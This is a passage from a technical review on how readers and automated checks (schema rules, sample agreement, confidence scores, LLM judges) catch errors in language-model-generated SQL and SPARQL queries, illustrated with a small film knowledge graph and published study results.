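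GPT-5.4 did better when it debugged the queries without the participants, reaching 90–100% accuracy, although results varied between tasks and models. The participants' prompts partly explain the difference. Of 60 prompts that included or referred to SQL, 33 gave the model neither the task's requirements nor the database's schema. Without the requirements, a model can look for odd code but cannot compare the query with the question. Some participants left information out on purpose, and undergraduates in particular often wanted a hint rather than the solution.

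The recordings also show how people check a query when they take the trouble:

- Twelve of the 16 matched parts of the written task to parts of the SQL, which is the phrase-by-phrase check.
- Thirteen invented a concrete case and worked out what the query would return for it.
- Thirteen traced a proposed repair clause by clause, and 13 ran one to look at the output.
- Five ran parts of a query separately to see the intermediate results.

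One participant, a beginner, made up a small dataset and ran the faulty query on it, which made the mistake much easier to see. The film graph helps in the same way. Wikidata is too large to check a query against by eye, but the film graph has only nine facts, so almost anyone can see what a query on it should return.

Volunteers in a study about debugging spent a median of 5.5 minutes working out what a query did and 1.3 minutes testing a repair. In 29% of attempts, they never reached the testing stage. A user who only wants to know who directed a film will probably spend much less time on either.

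### Explaining a SPARQL query in English

Most users of a public knowledge graph can't read SPARQL, so they need a translation. *INTERACSPARQL* (Jian, Dong and Özsu, 2025) describes one of the few systems that provide it. The paper's main example is a question about a television show that starred Rowan Atkinson, had four seasons and started in 1983. GPT-4o's first query used the wrong code for Atkinson. It also used P1113, Wikidata's relation for the number of episodes, instead of P2437, the number of seasons.

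InteracSPARQL explains a query in three stages:

1. Ordinary software parses the query into a tree, with a branch for each triple pattern, filter and other part.
2. Fixed rules turn each branch into a sentence. The software looks up every code in the graph and adds its label, so P1113 appears with the words "number of episodes".
3. A language model rewrites these stiff sentences in better English, but keeps them in separate sections, each next to the piece of SPARQL that it describes.

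The explanation of the faulty pattern reads "Ensure the television series has exactly four episodes." A user who had asked for four seasons could catch the mistake without knowing SPARQL, whereas the only clue in the original query was a code. The mistake is still easy to miss, and one passage in the paper has the two labels swapped, stating that the system replaced the number of seasons with the number of episodes.

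The order of the stages matters because rules that work from the query can describe only what it contains, including its mistakes. A language model that knew the user's question might write "four seasons" because the user wanted that, hiding the error. InteracSPARQL reduces this risk by giving the model the rule-based sentences to polish, but a model still writes the final explanation. As a precaution, an interface could show the rule-based sentences too.

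Jian and colleagues tested whether the explanations keep the content of a query. They generated explanations from the correct queries for QALD-10, a set of Wikidata questions, and asked models to turn the explanations back into SPARQL. GPT-4o's queries had an F1 score of 0.930, compared with 0.136 when it had only the question. The explanations therefore contained almost everything needed to rebuild the queries. This is a useful test of completeness, but it doesn't show whether a reader would find a mistake, because a model can copy "four episodes" into a query without noticing that it should say "four seasons".

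The researchers also had people rate the explanations for clarity, completeness, correctness and usefulness, and reported substantial improvements. These ratings are useful because people can't check an explanation they can't follow, but they don't measure what share of faulty queries a reader would catch. A fluent explanation of the wrong query might even score well, because each sentence would be clear and describe the query correctly.

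A faithful explanation also won't include a condition that the query lacks. If the film query omits the date, its translation would be "Find the films that Ana wrote, then find who directed them." This reads well and matches the query, so the reader has to remember that the question said "after 2010". Showing the question beside the explanation would help.

### Experts, novices and the missing experiment

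Most of the evidence on SQL comes from people who know at least some SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng tested only people with SQL skills and make no claim about anyone else. Their participants' mistakes are discouraging because these were the readers most likely to benefit from seeing a query.

Explanations seem to appeal more to people with less experience. In Ning and colleagues' study, novices used the step-by-step explanations on 86% of the queries that came with them, and experienced users on 53%. For the diagrams, the figures were 88% and 43%. One experienced participant found it redundant to break queries down because most errors "can be found at first glance". These figures measure how often people used the tools, not whether they found the errors. The SQLucid study gives more direct evidence, since its system narrowed the performance gap between novices and experts, at least on SQL.

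People who knew little SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks with NaLIR, an older system, compared with 56 when they used a search interface with menus of filters. This is strong evidence that such people can get answers from a database by asking in ordinary language, but much weaker evidence that they could recognize a wrong answer if the system misunderstood them.

None of these experiments measured how often people catch errors in Prolog or SPARQL queries, or compared such queries with free-text reasoning about the same question. The SQL results may not carry over exactly. A Prolog query can be shorter than the equivalent SQL, but far fewer people have learned to read Prolog. SPARQL queries can also contain codes such as P1113, which most readers would have to look up. In both languages, a novice may overlook a reversed relation because they don't know that the order of the terms matters.

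The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could take a few dozen questions about a small graph and produce a right and a wrong answer to each. One group of readers would see free-text reasoning, another the query and its result, a third the query with the matching facts, and a fourth a plain-language explanation made from the query by fixed rules. Every version of a wrong answer would have to contain the same mistake, which is not easy because a wrong item code has no exact counterpart in a sentence that just says "Ana". About half the answers should be right, so that the experiment also measures how often readers see mistakes that aren't there. The readers should include people who know the subject but not the query language.

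Those last readers matter most for a system like ExpasyGPT. A biologist may see that an enzyme doesn't belong in the results but not know which line of the SPARQL query caused the error. Someone fluent in SPARQL could follow every line without knowing that the enzyme is wrong. Testing biologists and SPARQL experts separately, and then in pairs, would show whether checking a query takes one kind of knowledge or both.

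## Can software check the query for the reader?

Software can check a query far more easily than prose, because a query follows a fixed grammar and each name in it should match something in the graph. The simplest checks need only the query and the graph. Others need a schema, several queries for the same question, or a second language model. Here is what each check can do with the question "Who directed the films Ana wrote after 2010?"

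| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A missing bracket | `cal` in place of `ana` |
| Existence of names | `screenplay_by`, which is not in the graph | `written_by(F, D)` in place of `directed_by(F, D)` |
| Types and schema | `written_by(ana, F)`, which treats Ana as a film | No condition on the year |
| Agreement among samples | One query in five leaves out the year | All five leave out the year |
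| Second model as judge | No condition on the year, if the judge notices | The release year, when the user meant the year of writing |

### Syntax and names

A parser immediately rejects a query with a missing bracket. Software can check names almost as easily by looking up every entity and relation in the graph. Running the query also exposes many invented names. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) put invented identifiers into correct queries for the protein database UniProt, and about 80% of the altered queries returned nothing.

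Language models' own mistakes are much harder to find this way. When seven models answered 210 UniProt questions three times each, an empty result exposed only 2.5% of their wrong answers. An empty result can also be correct. In tests with SQL, Venkat and Anjali found that answers based on an empty result were right 3–7% of the time on BIRD but 73% of the time on Spider. A rule that withheld all such answers would therefore suit BIRD but not Spider.

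Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, tested how well various signals separated right queries from wrong ones, using SQL that GPT-4o-mini wrote for 800 BIRD questions. Richardson measured this with AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right query above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Checking whether a query ran and returned any rows scored 0.500.

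### Types and schemas

If a schema declares that `written_by` links a film to a person, in that order, software can reject `written_by(ana, F)` because Ana is not a film. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, wrote rules of this kind for SPARQL. In one of their examples, a query reverses the relation `soldByAgent` and so looks for agents sold by insurance policies. The software describes the conflict in a sentence, and a language model rewrites the query, up to three times. Accuracy was 72.55%, compared with 54.2% in an earlier test without the rules. In another 8% of cases, the system replied that it didn't know. Both researchers worked for data.world, whose product uses the check.

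*SAGA* describes a system that applies type constraints while the model is still choosing relations, so clearly unsuitable relations are not among its options.

A rise in accuracy doesn't show how often such rules object to a correct query. Orzechowski and colleagues measured this for several checks on UniProt. One check used the database's published ontology, a formal description of its kinds of things and relations. Another used a schema that software derived from the data, allowing any pattern that occurred at least five times. The table covers 3,383 answers from the seven models, of which 15.5% were wrong:

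| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flagged answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% |
| Published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| Schema derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% |
| SPARQL-LLM's validator | 5.5% | 6.5% | 13.5% |
| Allemang and Sequeda's six rules for the query's conditions | 34.8% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% |

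If software had flagged answers at random, 15.5% of the flagged ones would have been wrong, so checking queries against the published ontology was barely better than chance. Allemang and Sequeda also have two rules for a query's output. With those included, their check flagged about 90% of all answers, right or wrong, presumably because the rules reject results that contain identifiers, and the models in this test were supposed to submit identifiers.

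Most of the published ontology's false alarms came from undeclared terms. If the film graph's schema left out `release_year`, for example, the check would reject the correct query for using it. Some declarations also contradict the data. UniProt's ontology declares decimal values for one property, but all 139 stored values are whole numbers.

The errors these checks miss are a bigger problem for auditing. Orzechowski and colleagues also changed the meaning of correct queries without changing their form, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum. Checks against the published ontology and the schema from the data caught none of the 245 altered queries. A film query without `Y > 2010` would pass for the same reason, since everything left in it fits the schema.

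### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to have the model answer the same question several times, independently, and compare the results. Venkat and Anjali define agreement as the share of samples whose result matches the one the user sees:

```
A = (1/K) × Σ 1( R_k matches R_0 )
```

K is the number of samples, R_0 is the displayed result, and R_k is the result of sample k. The sum includes R_0, so if the query ran, A is at least 0.2 with five samples.

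In the version of the film graph where Dee directed *Birch*, the user sees "Ben", three other samples also return Ben, and one leaves out the year and returns Ben and Dee. Four of the five results match the answer shown, so A = 4/5 = 0.8. If the user had seen "Ben and Dee", A would be 1/5 = 0.2. On the original graph, the query without the year could also return just Ben, so all five results could match even though one query is wrong.

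### An audit of a confidence score

Venkat and Anjali used this measure in an audit of a commercial system that answers questions about an organisation's records. They founded and work for Numberz.ai, which develops the system, though many of their findings are unfavourable to its design. The system gives each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. It shows answers that score at least 0.80, shows those from 0.60 up to 0.80 with a warning, and withholds the rest.

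The original score combined a measure of agreement with several checks. Software checked that the tables existed, that the joins between them made sense, and that numbers in the written reply appeared in the results. A language model checked that the reply covered the whole question and looked for unsupported claims. The designers chose the weights and thresholds by judgement.

In the first test, GPT-5.1 answered each of BIRD's questions five times. Of the 1,515 answers that received a usable label, 72.9% were right. The confidence score had an AUROC of 0.624, so a right answer outscored a wrong one only about 62% of the time. The system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers, along with 35.7% of the right ones.

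Agreement alone scored 0.721 on the same answers, so the original formula was discarding useful information. It took the lower of the agreement score and a checklist score, which fell to zero if the language model found any unsupported claim. Many of those claims were asides, such as a remark that a certain superpower appeared often in the data. One such aside could reduce the final score to zero even when five results matched.

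The checks had looked much better on errors that the researchers planted. The system withheld all 240 answers that contained a fake table, a bad join, a placeholder value or a wrong number in the text. GPT-5.1's own mistakes were usually less obvious.

Venkat and Anjali then wrote a new rule that started from agreement. Four or five matching results were enough to show an answer, three led to a warning, and the system withheld anything with fewer. The other checks could only lower the score. They pre-registered a test of this rule on Spider, which means that they fixed the rule, its thresholds and their hypotheses before generating any Spider answers. These are the results for 983 answers, 92.6% of which were right:

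| | Original score | New rule | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.566 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| Right answers withheld | 49.0% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 54.8% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Answers shown without a warning | 49.7% | 73.6% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 93.9% | 95.7% | 95.5% |

The new rule ranked answers much better than the original score and withheld far fewer right ones. But answers shown without a warning were right 95.7% of the time, only about three points above the base rate of 92.6%. The new rule also withheld fewer wrong answers, partly because it withheld fewer answers overall.

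Agreement alone ranked answers slightly better than the new rule, though the difference could be due to chance. Of the 166 answers that the additional checks removed from the group shown without a warning, 157 were right. Venkat and Anjali suggest that the checks may be more useful on messier records than those in these benchmarks, but they haven't tested that.

The language model GPT-5.4 judged which answers were right. Two people checked ten of its Spider labels and agreed with all of them, but ten is too few to estimate its error rate. On BIRD, rebuilding the labelling software raised measured accuracy from 72.9% to 82.6% on largely the same answers. When Venkat and Anjali compared results with those of the reference queries, without a model's judgement, the new rule still beat the original on Spider (0.669 against 0.551). The test was also weaker because only 73 Spider answers were wrong,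 fewer than the researchers' minimum of 100, and because they had lost their original test software and had to rebuild it and some of the prompts.

Both benchmarks use SQL. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) used two sets of questions about Freebase to test a different way of deciding when to withhold an answer. Their software finds the training questions most similar to a new one and uses them as votes on which relations to follow. The check passes if the winning path has enough votes and leads to an answer in the graph. Answers that passed were right 81.5% of the time on WebQSP and 62.1% on Complex WebQuestions.

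When Jwa and colleagues also required the path to lead to exactly one answer, those figures rose to 89.8% and 95.9%, but the system answered only 17.6% and 4.9% of the questions. For example, it would not list Ana's films, because there are two. An answer counts as right here if it matches the recorded answer, and the audit of these datasets found that only about half of the recorded answers it checked were factually correct.

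### Comparing the query with the question

If all five samples leave out the year, A = 1 and the system shows the answer with full confidence. Agreement measures how consistently a model answers, and a model can be consistently wrong. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that high agreement is misleading only when a single wrong answer accounts for it. Five different mistakes would produce low agreement, but if a question is easy to misread in one particular way, every sample can contain the same mistake.

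On some tasks, samples often agree on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 on hard multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Wrong answers coincide more easily among four options than among queries, but Richardson found a similar weakness in SQL. Agreement was least informative on the simpler queries, where the model was often unanimously wrong.

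Catching a shared misreading requires comparing the query with the question. Rademaker, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Verification of LLM generated SPARQL queries*, did this with formal logic in a system for chemists. A handwritten grammar of English turns a question such as "What is the mass of benzene?" into a logical formula. Other software turns the SPARQL query into a second formula, which states that the item Q2270 has some value for the relation P2067. Further rules link "benzene" to Q2270 and "mass" to P2067. A theorem prover then tests whether the question's formula implies the query's. If the model had used the code for a different property, the proof would fail.

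The test checks only whether the question implies the query, though, so it would miss a dropped condition. "Ben directed a film that Ana wrote after 2010" implies "Ben directed a film that Ana wrote", so a query without the year would pass. To catch this, the software would also have to check whether the query implies the question. Rademaker and colleagues presented the work as preliminary, limited it to simple factual questions, and did not measure how many errors the test caught.

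A language model can make the comparison without a grammar or handwritten rules. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models as Judges for SPARQL Query Correctness* (2025), Gashkov, Eltsova and colleagues used models to filter queries from two existing systems, QAnswer and MST5, on questions in English, German and Spanish. They gave each model the question, the query and a label for every Wikidata code, and asked it to answer yes or no: were the question and query "identical"? If the model answered "no", the user would get no answer. In one example, the question was who wrote *The Interpretation of Dreams*, but the query contained a code for Stanley Deser, and the label made that mistake visible.

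QAnswer produced 130 right and 308 wrong queries for the English questions. This is what some of the filters kept:

| Filter | Right queries kept | Wrong queries kept | Kept queries that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 308 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 57 | 13 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 104 | 33 | 76% |
| Mistral Large | 113 | 47 | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 119 | 94 | 56% |

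DeepSeek-R1 32B and Mistral Large kept most of the right queries and removed most of the wrong ones, which would greatly help someone who can't read SPARQL. Gashkov and colleagues report improvements for every model, but some are misleading. Their trust score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and ignores unanswered questions. QAnswer was wrong more often than right, so a filter could raise its score by rejecting everything. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rejected all 565 German queries and still achieved 77% of the maximum improvement. Spurious queries also counted as right.

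The models in that study are old, but judges also did better than agreement in Richardson's SQL results. The best measure of agreement had an AUROC of 0.675, while GPT-4o scored 0.770 as a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.776, and the two combined scored 0.822. Judges detect some errors better than others. In *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025), a benchmark of right and wrong SQL queries, six models scored from 58% to 83% at detecting a reversed sort order, but from 19% to 33% at detecting a wrong column, the closest SQL equivalent of a wrong relation.

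Retrying the answers a judge objects to can introduce more errors than it fixes. In the UniProt test, each model also judged its own answers, and caught more of the wrong ones than checks against either schema did. But when Orzechowski and colleagues had each model retry the answers it had flagged, the retries corrected 40 wrong answers and made 83 right ones wrong. Showing the user the objection and keeping the original answer would avoid those new errors.

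Using a judge from another company may help, but the evidence is mixed. Richardson found that GPT-4o and Claude made different errors, with a correlation of only 0.43 between their scores. Venkat and Anjali also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the Spider questions, and taking into account whether it agreed with GPT-5.1 raised the AUROC of agreement from 0.749 to 0.800. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied judges' choices between pairs of responses, found that judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one collection of benchmark results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. More accurate models had more errors in common, so they may not make better independent checks.

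### Information from outside the model

Even a perfect judge can't use information it doesn't have. Venkat and Anjali describe a user who asked how many pounds of water a government organisation had used each year. The system read the annual storage reports, which had columns for chemical and pounds, and gave a figure of 329,949 pounds for 2024. Repeated runs chose the same tables. Every table existed and every number in the reply came from the results, so the answer passed the automatic checks. But the reports gave the total weight of stored products that contained water, rather than the weight of water used.

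An expert at the organisation explained that "used" meant the weight of the chemical in products that staff had issued. With that definition, the system traced the issue records to each product's ingredients and returned 2,619 pounds for the 2024 fiscal year. The two figures cover different periods, and nobody has independently checked the second, so comparing them shows the type of mistake but not its size. Similarly, the system counted two sites instead of 213 because the model had not been told that the organisation had stopped filling in a column.

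The organisation could also turn a definition like this into a check by recording a rule that questions about use must draw on the issue records. Software could then flag any query that reads the storage reports instead. Venkat and Anjali plan to test whether such rules catch shared misreadings without withholding too many right answers, but they have no results yet.

Only the user can say whether "after 2010" in the film question refers to release or to writing. A system could ask, and if the user means writing, no query over this graph can answer the question.
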